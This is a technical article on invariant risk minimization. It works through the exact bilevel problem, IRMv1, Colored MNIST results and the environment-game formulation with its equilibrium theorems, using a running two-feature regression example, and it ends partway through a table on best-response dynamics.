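# Solving invariant risk minimization as a two-level problem: games, bilevel optimization, Bayesian and sparse methods

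## The two-level problem behind invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training predictive models on data from several sources. It aims for a model that relies only on relationships between input and label that hold in every source, since those are the most likely to hold in a new one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), using the example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cow photographs from one country show grass, and 90% of those from another. The link between grass and cows varies between the countries, while the link between a cow's shape and its label does not. Shuffling all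 the photographs together destroys that information, so IRM keeps the sources separate in order to use it.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is an optimization problem whose constraints each contain another optimization problem. Practitioners seldom solve it in that form, and most use a simpler substitute called IRMv1. A smaller line of research has tried to stay closer to the original using games, adversaries, explicit two-level optimization, Bayesian estimation and sparsity. To judge these attempts, we need to state the original problem exactly.

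### The exact problem

An *environment* $e$ is a data source or condition, such as a country, a hospital or a year, with its own distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The model consists of a *representation* $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a *classifier* $w$, which turns the features into a prediction ("classifier" also covers the last layer of a regression model). The complete predictor is $w \circ \Phi$, and its *risk* in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, $R_e(w \circ \Phi) = \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(w(\Phi(X)), Y)]$. A *spurious feature* is one whose relation to the label changes between environments, like the grass.

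Now hold the representation fixed and let a single environment pick whichever classifier gives it the lowest risk. This is that environment's *lower-level problem*. A representation and a classifier together form an *invariant predictor* if the same classifier solves the lower-level problem of every training environment. The exact problem is to find the best invariant predictor:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

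Without the constraint, this problem is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data. IRM adds the requirement that no environment could lower its own risk by using a different classifier. The objective is still needed because a representation that maps every input to the same value can satisfy the constraint while being useless for prediction.

For squared error or cross-entropy, and with no restriction on the classifier, the constraint means that the expected label for any given value of the features is the same in every environment. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, write the permitted classes of representations and classifiers into the problem explicitly and point out that the set of invariant predictors depends on them. For example, requiring a classifier to be optimal among linear functions of the features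 is a weaker condition than requiring it to be optimal among all functions of them.

### A worked example with two features

A small regression, adapted from the one with which Arjovsky and colleagues open their argument, makes the definitions concrete:

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \zeta.$$

The variables $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ are independent with mean zero. $X_1$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance 1 in every environment, while $\zeta$ has variance 1 in environment 1 and variance 4 in environment 2. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $Y$ whose noise level depends on the environment. The loss is squared error and the classifiers are linear.

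If the representation keeps both features, the best coefficients on $(X_1, X_2)$ are (0.5, 0.5) in environment 1 and (0.8, 0.2) in environment 2, where the copy is less reliable. Each optimum is unique, so no classifier is optimal in both environments and this representation is inadmissible. $X_2$ alone is also inadmissible, since its best coefficient is 2/3 in environment 1 and 1/3 in environment 2. $X_1$ alone is admissible because its best coefficient is 1 in both. Comparing coefficients is sufficient here because, as *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes, the IRM condition reduces to equal regression coefficients across environments when the representation selects a subset of the features and the loss is squared error. The empty representation is also admissible, but it predicts 0 and has risk 2, so the exact problem selects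 $X_1$, which has risk 1.

ERM finds a different solution. On the pooled data, the best coefficients are (0.71, 0.29), and the average risk is 0.71, which is lower than 1. But this predictor does worse in a new environment where the copy has changed sign, $X_2 = -Y + \zeta$ with $\zeta$ of variance 1.

| Predictor, as coefficients on $(X_1, X_2)$ | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Risk when $X_2$ reverses |
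|---|---|---|---|
| Best for environment 1 (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| Best for environment 2 (0.8, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| ERM (0.71, 0.29) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| Invariant (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always predict 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

After the reversal, ERM does slightly worse than a predictor that ignores its input. The invariant predictor's risk is unchanged, but it was higher than ERM's in both training environments. If the new environment had resembled the old ones, for example with $\zeta$ of variance 2, ERM would have been the better choice, with a risk of about 0.67. The value of invariance therefore depends on how far conditions may change.

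### Why the exact problem is hard

Two features have four subsets, and a few lines of algebra are enough to determine which of them qualify. In general, each candidate representation creates a new lower-level problem in every environment, and a solver must minimize all of them to determine whether the candidate is admissible.

The environments' solutions must then overlap. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) stresses that this is unconventional, because one classifier must minimize several losses at once, whereas ordinary training minimizes an aggregate. Minimizing the sum of the losses does not meet this requirement. On both features of the example, the sum has its minimum at (0.71, 0.29), the ERM solution, which is optimal in neither environment. Environments can share an optimal classifier even when each has only one, as happens on $X_1$ alone,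 where the two optima coincide. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) therefore overstate the requirement in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* when they hold that each environment needs several optimal classifiers if they are to share one. They are right, however, that two-level problems become much harder once the lower level has many solutions.

The hardest part is improving the representation. Suppose the representation is $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ scales the spurious feature $X_2$. The best classifier is $(0.5, 0.5/c)$ in environment 1 and $(0.8, 0.2/c)$ in environment 2. As $c$ shrinks, the second coefficient grows to compensate, so the predictions do not change. The spurious feature vanishes and the classifiers agree only at $c = 0$, so every nonzero $c$ is inadmissible, however small.

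Gradient methods work poorly here. They require the implicit gradient, which measures how the lower-level solution changes as the representation changes. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) explains that this gradient exists only under fairly strong assumptions, typically that the lower-level problem is strongly convex and has a single solution. In the example, those assumptions hold for every $c$ except 0, where all values of the second coefficient are equally good, and the implicit gradient grows like $1/c^2$ as $c$ approaches 0. Arjovsky and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to penalize the distance between a candidate classifier and each environment's best one. For the candidate (1, 0), the squared distance in environment 1 is $0.25 + 0.25/c^2$, which is about 25 at $c = 0.1$ and about 2,500 at $c = 0.01$, but the distance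 drops to zero at the solution, $c = 0$.

Complexity theory gives little hope that a cleverer algorithm could avoid these difficulties in general. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, proved that a two-level problem whose functions are all smooth can still have an upper-level objective with many jumps. They also proved that when the functions are polynomials, the problem is harder in the worst case than the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. But these results cover all two-level problems, and IRM might have been one of the easy ones.

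Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove a hardness result much closer to this case in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They consider a linear model with two environments and exactly known variances and covariances, so there is no sampling error. Even then, it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty subset of the features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments, so a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP. The problem stays NP-hard when the data identify the right answer, and settling for a reasonable prediction error does not make it tractable. In sparse regression, by contrast, a convex penalty gives good predictions with little computation even when it picks the wrong variables. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, add a conditional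 result about instances that can be sampled. If a certain sparse-recovery task is hard, then there are environments where exhaustive search learns the invariant structure from a modest number of examples but no polynomial-time method recovers it.

The result of Gu and colleagues applies to representations that select features, but IRM also permits representations that mix them. Mixing makes the constraint easier to satisfy. For linear predictors and squared error, each environment contributes one quadratic equation, so when features outnumber environments, a continuum of predictors can satisfy the constraint. There is no reason to expect most of them to be stable in other environments.

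### IRMv1 and what it gives up

Arjovsky and colleagues got round the discontinuity by changing what they measured. Instead of the distance to the best classifier, they measured how badly the current classifier violates the first-order condition for being the best. For the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$ and the classifier (1, 0), this violation, once squared, is proportional to $c^2$ in both environments: a smooth bowl with its lowest point at the invariant solution. Next they removed a redundancy. Doubling the representation and halving the classifier leaves the predictor unchanged, so one may fix the classifier in advance and let the representation adapt to it. For linear classifiers they showed that a single number is enough, and they set it to 1. The representation then outputs the prediction itself, and the result is IRMv1:

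$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the risk in environment $e$. For the ERM solution of the example, it is about −0.24 in environment 1, where larger predictions would reduce the risk, and +0.24 in environment 2, where smaller ones would. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, so they don't affect ERM, but IRMv1 squares each one separately, so both add to its penalty.

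IRMv1 makes the problem manageable for ordinary training software through two simplifications. It fixes the classifier and compares it only with multiples of itself, and it accepts a small gradient instead of requiring optimality, with the weight $\lambda$ determining how small. In the two-feature example, the restriction to multiples does no harm, because (1, 0) and (0, 0) are the only linear predictors whose gradient is zero in both environments. The soft penalty, however, leaves some weight on the spurious feature $X_2$. Near the invariant solution, the penalty can grow as slowly as the fourth power of the coefficient on $X_2$, while the training risk falls in direct proportion to that coefficient. The coefficient therefore shrinks only in inverse proportion to the cube root of $\lambda$, and at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ it is still about 0.036. This does little damage here, but it shows that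 a predictor can have a small penalty without being invariant.

### Colored MNIST

Researchers have tested nearly every method in this field on a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that a random 25% of labels are flipped. Each image is then coloured red or green to match this noisy label, and the colour is flipped at random with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in the training environments but only 10% in the test environment. The shape of the digit predicts it with 75% accuracy in all three, which is the most that any model that ignores colour can achieve, given the label noise.

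In the 2019 experiments, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test time. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a model trained on grey images reached 73.0% at test time. The comparison somewhat favoured IRMv1. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that its settings were selected using results that included the test environment, whereas the settings for ERM were arbitrary.

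IRMv1, the relaxation, has worked better in some settings than in others. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's original authors, calls the evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM limited. Yet *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on text. The experimenters planted shortcuts in three collections of documents by three different mechanisms, varied the strength of each shortcut between two training environments and reversed it at test time. IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine combinations of collection and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. These conditions favoured IRMv1, because the environments were built to expose the shortcut and only a linear layer was trained on top of a frozen language model, which keeps the task close to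 the linear setting where IRMv1 is best understood. The benefit nearly disappeared when the shortcut was actors' names, which carry meaning of their own. Accuracy was 73.9% under ERM, 74.5% under IRMv1 at $\lambda = 10$ and 70.4% at $\lambda = 100$.

### Three gaps

A method can fall short of ideal invariance for three separate reasons, and fixing one may not help with the other two.

One gap is between the relaxation and the exact problem, which Kamath and colleagues demonstrated by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. They set the label noise to 10% and the training colour-flip rates to 0.2 and 0.25, and they used the true distributions so that neither sampling nor optimization could explain the results. When the colour-flip rate rises to 0.9, the exact solution has a loss of 0.18 and ERM has a loss of 0.28. The solution with a scalar classifier,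 which IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows, has a loss of 0.38. It relies on colour *more* than ERM does. Its four possible outputs are roughly ±0.96 and ±0.29, one for each combination of digit and colour. The gradient condition holds because no common rescaling of these outputs would help either environment. A free classifier could adjust each output separately and would choose different adjustments in the two environments, which would show that the representation is not invariant. Adding training environments does not fix this as long as their colour-flip rates stay below 0.28. A finite $\lambda$ allows further errors. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that has a tiny gradient penalty but still coincides with ERM on most inputs from a distant environment.

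Sampling error can also make the constraint reject the right representation. Suppose each environment of the two-feature example supplies 1,000 examples. The estimated coefficient on $X_1$ then has a standard error of about 0.03, so the estimates might be 1.02 in one environment and 0.97 in the other. The exact constraint would then reject $X_1$, the representation it should select. Kamath and colleagues moved the parameters of three two-bit environments by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, and the only remaining solution with a scalar classifier was to predict 0 everywhere. Some tolerance is therefore unavoidable on real data, and a soft penalty provides it while a perfect solver of the exact problem would not. With large networks, the constraint can instead be too easy to satisfy, because a network that perfectly fits every training example satisfies it whatever features the network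 uses.

The last gap is between invariance in the training environments and success in new ones, and better optimization cannot close it. If $\zeta$ had variance 1 in both training environments, the coefficients (0.5, 0.5) would be optimal in both. Solving the exact problem would select them over $X_1$ because their risk is lower, at 0.5, but that risk would rise to 3.5 after the reversal. Grunenwald and colleagues found the same on text. When the shortcut is equally strong in both environments, there is no difference for IRMv1 to detect, and it behaves like ERM. Diverse training environments do not guarantee success either. If a new environment changed the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$, the predictor that was invariant in training would be wrong there, and the training data could not have revealed this.

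## Invariant predictors as equilibria of a game between environments

IRMv1 avoids the lower-level problems by fixing the classifier in advance. Ahuja and colleagues instead let the classifier vary and gave each environment its own. The predictor uses the average of these classifiers, and each environment's classifier is trained to reduce the predictor's risk in that environment. This is a game with the environments as players, and under one assumption about the permitted classifiers, its equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. The formulation has no penalty weight to tune and does not restrict the classifier to a single number.

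### The ensemble game

Suppose there are $m$ training environments. The game starts with a representation $\Phi$ that all of them share. Each environment $e$ then chooses a classifier $w^e$ from the permitted class, and the model predicts with the average:

$$w^{av} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} w^q.$$

In classification, the model averages the scores before converting them to probabilities. The order matters because the proof below relies on scores being able to take any real value.

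Environment $e$ minimizes the risk of the *average* on its own data, $R_e(w^{av} \circ \Phi)$, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble train separately. In the two-feature example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $Y$, separate training on both features gives (0.5, 0.5) in environment 1 and (0.8, 0.2) in environment 2. Their average, (0.65, 0.35), is optimal in neither. In the game, if environment 2 stays at (0.8, 0.2), the best response of environment 1 is to move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8), because that brings the average to (0.5, 0.5).

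A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of classifiers from which no environment can lower its own risk by changing its own classifier alone. Ahuja and colleagues put this condition in place of the original constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w^{av}}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w^{av} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^e \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e\Big(\tfrac{1}{m}\Big[\bar w + \sum_{q \neq e} w^q\Big] \circ \Phi\Big)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

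The objective is the same as in the exact problem, which requires a single $w$ to solve every lower-level problem. Here each environment has its own variable, which an algorithm can update while holding the others fixed.

### The equivalence theorem

Ahuja and colleagues assume that the sum of any two permitted classifiers, and any multiple of one, is also a permitted classifier. They call this affine closure. Under this assumption, they prove that for any representation and any finite number of environments, a set of classifiers is a Nash equilibrium if and only if its average is optimal in every environment.

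To go from an invariant predictor to an equilibrium, take a classifier $w$ that is optimal on $\Phi$ in every environment, and split it into any $m$ permitted classifiers whose average is $w$. The simplest split gives every environment $w$ itself. If environment $e$ now replaces its classifier with some $\bar w$, the average becomes

$$w' = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\bar w + \sum_{q\neq e} w^q\Big].$$

By the closure assumption, $w'$ is a permitted classifier. Since $w$ has the lowest risk in environment $e$ of any permitted classifier, $w'$ cannot have a lower one. No environment can lower its risk by changing, so the split is an equilibrium.

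To go from an equilibrium to an invariant predictor, suppose that the average $w$ is not optimal in some environment $e$, so that another permitted classifier $w'$ has a lower risk there. Environment $e$ can then switch to

$$\tilde w^e = m\,w' - \sum_{q \neq e} w^q.$$

Closure guarantees that $\tilde w^e$ is permitted. Averaging it with the other classifiers cancels their contributions and leaves exactly $w'$. Switching to $\tilde w^e$ lowers the risk in environment $e$, so the original set was not an equilibrium.

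For example, suppose both environments use weights (0.5, 0.5) on the two features. The average is optimal in environment 1 but has a risk of 1.25 in environment 2, where (0.8, 0.2) would have a risk of 0.80. Environment 2 can switch to $2 \times (0.8, 0.2) - (0.5, 0.5) = (1.1, -0.1)$, which moves the average to (0.8, 0.2).

The proof shows that any single environment can move the average to any permitted classifier, whatever classifiers the others choose, so at equilibrium the average must be optimal for every environment rather than a compromise between them. Given this control, the match between equilibria and invariant predictors, which Ahuja and colleagues call remarkable, is close to a restatement of the original constraint. The game formulation offers a different way to compute the predictor, by solving several separate minimizations instead of finding one classifier that must satisfy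 every environment at once.

The theorem also applies to one class of classifiers at a time, and the choice of class determines how strict the test is. Using separate classifiers does not by itself remove IRMv1's restriction to linear classifiers, although *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) presents it as doing so. If the classifiers can only rescale the representation's output, as in IRMv1, the equilibria are the predictors that IRMv1 accepts in the limit of a large penalty. These include the two-bit Colored MNIST solution that relies on colour more than ERM does. If the classifiers are unrestricted, that solution's representation has no equilibrium, so the game rules it out.

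### Which classifiers qualify

The assumption holds for linear functions, polynomials, kernel classifiers, functions with a finite $L^p$ norm, and weighted sums of any number of simple classifiers, as in boosting. It places no condition on the representation, so a deep network with a linear last layer also satisfies it if the game is over the last layer only.

ReLU networks, whose units output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise, are a harder case. Ahuja and colleagues list ReLU networks of arbitrary depth among the qualifying classes, but their appendix establishes this only approximately. It shows that such networks can approximate the classifier used in the proof to within any $\epsilon > 0$ in mean absolute difference. If the slope of the loss never exceeds $L$, as with cross-entropy, then the risks of the network and the classifier differ by at most $L\epsilon$.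 A close enough network therefore still improves on the current average, so the contradiction in the proof still holds.

This caution is unnecessary if the networks may be of any size. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that ReLU networks represent exactly the continuous functions with finitely many linear pieces. Sums and scalar multiples of these functions have the same form, so the class is exactly closed under both operations.

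But the assumption fails for networks of a fixed size, which are what practitioners train. A network with one hidden unit can represent $\max(0, z)$ or $\max(0, -z)$, but their average is $|z|/2$, which needs two hidden units. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) shows that for a fixed architecture and any of the usual activation functions, multiples of a network stay in the class but averages can leave it. It also shows that for ReLU networks, averages can lie arbitrarily far from every network in the class. If an average lies some distance from the class, multiplying the networks by 100 gives another average of networks in the class that lies 100 times as far from it.

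Both halves of the proof can then fail, so when the classifiers are fixed-size networks, the equivalence motivates the game but is not guaranteed to hold. If an environment switches to a different network, the new average may be better than any single network of the permitted size, so an invariant predictor need not be an equilibrium. The network $\tilde w^e$ that would correct a bad average may also not exist at that size, so an equilibrium need not be invariant.

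### The game on the two-feature example

Linear classifiers satisfy the assumption exactly, so the two-feature example is a fair test of the theorem. If both classifiers use only $X_1$ and their coefficients average $a$, the averaged classifier has risk $1 + (1-a)^2$ in both environments, which is lowest at $a = 1$. Any two coefficients that average 1 are therefore an equilibrium. For example, 3 and −1 are an equilibrium because if environment 1 chooses 3, environment 2 can do no better than −1, and vice versa. Each of these classifiers has a risk of 5 on its own, which is worse than the risk of 2 from always predicting 0. There are infinitely many equilibria, but they all have the same average, and only that average is meaningful.

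The game has no equilibrium when the classifiers use both features, because the two environments' best responses lead to different averages of their classifiers. Regardless of the other's classifier, environment 1's best response brings the average to (0.5, 0.5), and environment 2's brings it to (0.8, 0.2).

| Representation | Best classifier in environment 1 | Best classifier in environment 2 | Equilibria with linear classifiers |
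|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | any | any | every pair; the prediction is 0 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | every pair that averages 1 |
| $X_2$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | none |
| $(X_1, X_2)$ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) | none |
| $(X_1, cX_2)$ with $c \neq 0$ | (0.5, 0.5/$c$) | (0.8, 0.2/$c$) | none |

The representations with an equilibrium are the admissible ones, as the theorem requires. Among these, the objective selects $X_1$, as in the exact problem.

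The last row shows that an equilibrium exists only at $c = 0$, so the discontinuity that made the exact problem hard remains. The game also does not make the right features easier to find. By the equivalence, the feature-selection question that Gu and colleagues proved NP-hard is the same as asking whether some non-empty subset of features has a game whose equilibrium average uses every feature in that subset.

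### When a regression game has no equilibrium

The example illustrates a general result about linear regression. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020) proved in *Linear Regression Games* that, with unbounded classifiers, the game has an equilibrium if and only if the environments have the same least-squares solution.

They consider two environments whose features $X$ have mean zero. Let $\Sigma_e = \mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]$ be the covariance matrix of the features in environment $e$, which they assume to be positive definite, so that no feature is a linear combination of the others. Let $\rho_e = \mathbb{E}_e[XY]$. The least-squares solution in environment $e$ is then $w_e^* = \Sigma_e^{-1}\rho_e$, and it is unique. They let the two classifiers add up where the original game averages them, which only changes the scale. Environment $e$ minimizes

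$$R_e(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - (w_1 + w_2)^\top X)^2\big],$$

and the gradient with respect to its own classifier is

$$\nabla_{w_e} R_e = 2\,\Sigma_e(w_1 + w_2) - 2\rho_e.$$

The risk is convex and the classifier is unconstrained, so this gradient must be zero at an equilibrium, which requires $w_1 + w_2 = w_e^*$. This must hold in both environments, so an equilibrium exists only if $w_1^* = w_2^*$. Conversely, if the two solutions are equal, any pair of classifiers that sums to this shared solution sets both gradients to zero and is an equilibrium. The same argument applies to more than two environments, so no equilibrium exists if even one environment's solution differs from the rest.

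For both features of the running example,

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho_1 = \rho_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and inverting the matrices gives the familiar (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2).

If the least-squares coefficient on even one feature differs between environments, the game can have no equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues show this in a regression model with a hidden variable $H$ that influences both the label and a spurious feature. In its simplest form, $Y = \gamma X_1 + \eta H + \varepsilon$ and $X_2 = \theta H + \zeta$, where $H$ has variance 1 and $\zeta$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares coefficient on $X_1$ is $\gamma$ in every environment, and the coefficient on $X_2$ is $\theta\eta/(\theta^2 + \sigma^2)$. With $\theta = \sigma = 1$, the coefficient on $X_2$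 is 0.5 in an environment where $\eta = 1$ and 1 in an environment where $\eta = 2$. The game on both features therefore has no equilibrium, even though the coefficient on $X_1$ is the same in both environments.

Least-squares solutions estimated from finite samples in different environments almost never coincide, so the game almost never has an equilibrium, even on $X_1$, the right representation. Like the exact constraint, the game is so strict that sampling error alone can rule out $X_1$.

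The result also implies that the game's equilibria can improve on ERM only through the choice of representation. Suppose that on some fixed representation, one classifier is optimal in every environment. No other classifier has a lower risk in any environment, so this one also minimizes the sum of the risks, and ERM on the same representation reaches an optimal classifier too. For a fixed representation, the game therefore either has no equilibrium or has one that ERM would have matched.

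### Fixing the representation to the identity

It is therefore surprising that Ahuja and colleagues also state a theorem that the representation need not be learned. The theorem covers classifiers with a finite $L^p$ norm and representations that are invertible, differentiable and Lipschitz, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. If at least one invariant predictor with a finite $L^p$ norm exists under such representations, then the invariant predictors they yield are exactly those of the identity representation, which passes the raw input on unchanged. By the equivalence theorem, these are also the equilibria of the game on the raw input. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that one can fix $\Phi$ to the identity and play the game.

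The theorem's reasoning is sound. An invertible representation loses no information, so any function $f$ of the input is also a function of the features, namely $f \circ \Phi^{-1}$. The Lipschitz condition ensures that this function still has a finite norm. A flexible classifier can therefore do exactly as well on $\Phi(X)$ as on $X$, and a predictor that is optimal in one form is also optimal in the other.

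The condition that an invariant predictor exists is restrictive when the representation is invertible, because the predictor must then be the best function of *all* the inputs in every environment. For squared error, this means that the expected label given the full input must be the same in every environment, at least for inputs that occur in all of them. Spurious features whose relationship with the label varies between environments violate this requirement. In the running example with Gaussian variables, the expected label given both features differs between the environments, so no invariant predictor exists under any invertible representation. The invariant predictor that IRM is meant to find uses $X_1$ alone, and the map from $(X_1, X_2)$ to $X_1$ is not invertible because it discards $X_2$.

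Colored MNIST also fails the condition. When an image's shape indicates the label 1 and its colour agrees, the label is 1 with probability 92% in one training environment and 96% in the other. When the colour disagrees, the probabilities are 43% and 25%. No single function of shape and colour gives the correct probabilities in both environments, so under the true distributions, the game on the raw images has no equilibrium if the classifiers are flexible enough to use both features. Ahuja and colleagues nevertheless trained a version on this dataset with the representation fixed to the identity, and the theorem cannot explain any success it had.

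They also give a separate argument that the game on the raw input recovers the causal predictor. The label is $Y = g(X_S) + \varepsilon$, where $X_S$ are its causes and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of them. For any competing function $h$ of all the features, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - h)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g - h)^2] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(g - h)\,\varepsilon].$$

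The argument that $h = g$ is the best choice in every environment relies on dropping the last term. But that term vanishes only if the noise is uncorrelated with $h$, and independence from the causes does not ensure this when $h$ also uses other features. In the running example, $X_2$ contains $\varepsilon$ because it is a copy of the label. For $g = X_1$ and $h = 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ in environment 1, the three terms are 0.5, 1 and −1. The risk of $h$ is therefore 0.5, half that of the causal predictor, but dropping the last term would give 1.5. Ahuja and colleagues extend the claim to causes that appear in the data only through an invertible transformation, as an object's shape appears in pixels, and the same objection applies.

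The argument does hold when the noise has mean zero given all the features. The causal predictor is then the best function of the full input in every environment, and ERM with a flexible enough model would find it too.

### Bounded classifiers and the existence of equilibria

If $\Phi$ extracts the causes $X_S$ and the class of classifiers contains $g$, then any classifiers from that class, one per environment, that average to $g$ form an equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues guarantee an equilibrium for every representation, without such knowledge of the data, under two conditions. The classifiers must be linear, with weights in a closed, bounded and convex set with a non-empty interior, such as all vectors with entries between −2 and 2. The loss must be convex and continuous in the weights, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

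The proof applies a 1952 theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu, which guarantees an equilibrium when each player chooses from a bounded, closed and convex set and has a continuous payoff that is concave in that player's own choice. The payoff here is the negative of the risk, which is concave because the average is a linear function of each environment's weights and the loss is convex.

A bounded class is not closed under scaling, so only one direction of the equivalence holds. Averages stay within a convex set, so an invariant predictor from the bounded class is still an equilibrium. The converse can fail because the correction $m w' - \sum_{q \neq e} w^q$ may exceed the bound, leaving an environment unable to move the average to its own optimum. The existence theorem therefore guarantees that if every environment's equilibrium weights lie strictly inside the permitted set, their average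 is invariant among all linear classifiers. At such an equilibrium, no small change in an environment's weights lowers its risk. If the risk is convex, this local minimum is global, so the weights remain an equilibrium without the bound and the equivalence theorem applies again.

To apply the condition to the running example, let every coefficient lie between −2 and 2. On $X_1$, the pair 3 and −1 is no longer allowed, but the pair 1.5 and 0.5 is, and it lies in the interior and averages 1. $X_2$ had no equilibrium before but now has one at 2 and −4/3. The average is 1/3, the best coefficient for environment 2. Environment 1 would have a lower risk at an average of 2/3, but that would take a coefficient of 8/3, beyond the bound. This equilibrium uses only the spurious feature and is not invariant, and it fails the condition because the coefficient 2 is on the boundary.

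Ahuja and colleagues proved for bounded regression with two environments that if the least-squares solutions differ, at least one classifier lies on the boundary in every equilibrium. The interior condition can therefore hold only when the two solutions are the same, so it can be used to check a finished solution but doesn't help find one. It is also stricter than necessary, since on $X_1$ the pair 2 and 0 touches the boundary but still averages to the invariant coefficient 1.

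None of this carries over to neural networks as classifiers, because Debreu's conditions then conflict. If the players choose weights, the permitted set can be convex, but the risk is not a convex function of the weights. If they choose functions, the risk is convex, but Petersen and colleagues showed that the set of functions a fixed-size network can represent is not. Without a bound on the weights, an environment may have no best response. Petersen and colleagues proved that, for squared error, some targets have no best network of a given size, and the weights of networks that approach the infimum of the error grow without limit. They conjectured that ReLU networks would avoid this problem if distance were measured by the largest error at any input, but *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) disproved the conjecture for networks with two hidden layers.

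Bounding a network's weights ensures that each environment has a best response again, but it does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, in which each environment uses a single classifier. For such networks, Ahuja and colleagues could prove only that a mixed equilibrium exists, in which each environment draws its network at random from a probability distribution. The equivalence theorem covers only pure equilibria, so it does not guarantee invariance at a mixed equilibrium.

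## Training the game, and bounding it so that it converges

A natural way to look for an equilibrium is best-response dynamics, in which each environment in turn computes its best response to the others' current classifiers until no classifier changes. Ahuja and colleagues used this procedure for the ensemble game, although they knew of no method guaranteed to find an equilibrium in games of this kind. When the best classifier differs between environments, the game has no equilibrium and the procedure never converges. Bounding the classifiers makes it converge, at least in linear regression, but usually to a predictor that is not invariant.

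### One coefficient, two environments

Suppose a regression has a single feature whose best coefficient is 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.3 in environment 2. As in the regression game, the ensemble is the sum of the two environments' coefficients rather than their average. The risk in each environment then depends only on how far the sum is from that environment's best value, so its best response is the coefficient that makes the sum equal that value. Both coefficients start at 0, and environment 1 moves first.

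| Turn | Who moves | No bound: coefficients | No bound: sum | Bound of 2: coefficients | Bound of 2: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environment 1 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Environment 2 | 0.8, −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8, −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Environment 1 | 1.3, −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3, −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Environment 2 | 1.3, −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3, −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | Environment 1 | 1.8, −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8, −1.0 | 0.8 |
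| 6 | Environment 2 | 1.8, −1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8, −1.5 | 0.3 |
| 7 | Environment 1 | 2.3, −1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0, −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | Environment 2 | 2.3, −2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0, −1.7 | 0.3 |
| 9 | Environment 1 | 2.8, −2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0, −1.7 | 0.3 |

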